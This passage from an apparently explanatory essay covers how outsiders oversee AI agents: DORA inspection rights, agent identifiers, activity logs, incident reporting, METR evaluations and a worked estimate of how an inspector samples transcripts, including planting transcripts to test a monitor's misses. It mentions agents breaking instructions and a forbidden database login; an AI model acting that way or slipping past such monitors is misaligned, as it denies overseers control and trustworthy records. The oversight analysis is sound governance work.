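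European banks and their supervisors already have stronger inspection rights. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier on site and copy documents critical to the supplier's operations. If the bank's agents maintain its payment systems, its contract with Anthropic may need such a clause, and the bank should agree with Anthropic in advance on whether "documents" includes transcripts.

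### "Visibility into AI Agents"

All these demands assume somebody knows which agent acted and whom to ask. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that society often won't know this, and that it can't manage the risks of agents without knowing who uses them, where, why and how. The paper proposes three kinds of measure.

The first is an agent identifier, attached to what an agent sends, which shows the recipient that an agent sent it and perhaps which one. If the bank's agent opened a ticket in the tracking service, the service's staff would see that a machine wrote it and whom to contact about a problem. The other two are real-time monitoring and activity logs, much like the bank's own. Each of the three can be more or less intrusive. An identifier might contain only the words "AI agent", or it might link to a record of the model, the deployer and the tools the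 agent can use. A log might hold only timings or, for agents in dangerous settings, whole transcripts.

Chan and colleagues also consider people who run an agent on their own machines, without a large deployer as an intermediary. They suggest that companies supplying the computing power, or the tools and services that agents use, could make access conditional on some of these measures. This would cover more agents, but it would also make cloud companies and payment services inspect their customers.

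The same records that help trace a rogue agent could show a government whom a dissident's agent wrote to, or give a large AI company a detailed view of its customers' businesses. If only big companies can afford the monitoring measures, people will depend on those companies even more. The paper discusses limiting what anyone collects, spreading the data among several parties, and leaving room for agents outside the large platforms. It doesn't claim that these steps remove the conflict between tracing agents and avoiding these risks, and it calls for more work on the problem.

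Later papers have worked mostly on identifiers, which can reduce what others learn if they are designed well. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) attaches the identifier to a particular running instance of a system, so that an incident can be traced to one session without opening every session that used the same model. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending existing website login standards so that an agent can prove that a person authorised it, and for what. With such a credential, the bank's database would have rejected the forbidden login without anyone reading a transcript, because the engineer had never delegated access to live records.

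Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar are much more concerned about power in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They expect agents controlled by dominant technology companies to deepen surveillance, and argue for agents that users control, supported by public access to computing power and open standards. Their argument leaves room for identifiers and logs, but suggests that the person an agent serves should hold the detailed log and that others should have to give a reason before seeing it, much as the bank requires of its own analysts.

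### Showing outsiders less than a full copy

A few facts could answer most outsiders' questions. Publishing a count is the least intrusive way to provide them. The disclosures GovAI proposes, such as the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, reveal almost nothing about any client. These disclosures are only as reliable as the company's measurements, so an outsider should be able to check at least some of those measurements.

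Incident reports give more detail about fewer sessions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and exempts the reports from public records requests so that companies can be frank. But a company can't report an incident until it notices it, whatever the deadline. Anthropic took up to three months to find the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests.

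An evaluator can also read everything and publish a judgement about what the company left out. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, then publicly assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. The first approach is better for readers, because the company can't shape the evaluator's opinion of its redactions.

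On-site inspection without copying suits transcripts especially well. The inspector sees passwords and client names in context, but no copy of them leaves the building. However, nobody can repeat the analysis later. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face makes a related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A company could partly address the problem of repeatability by preserving exactly what the inspector read and giving her a digital fingerprint of each file. A second inspector or a court could then confirm years later that the evidence hadn't changed.

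Suppose the bank's supervisor sends an inspector to find out how often agents break their instructions. Five in every 10,000 sessions are harmful, so if she reads 300 chosen at random, which takes about 50 hours, she has only a 14% chance of seeing even one. She would find far more by reading every alert from one week, including those that analysts closed. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions, as assumed, that is about 105 transcripts, which would take 17 hours to read and contain 4.5 of the five harmful sessions on average. To learn about the harmful sessions the monitor misses, she could plant a dozen transcripts of her own, tell only the head of audit, and come back in a week to see which ones the bank had found.
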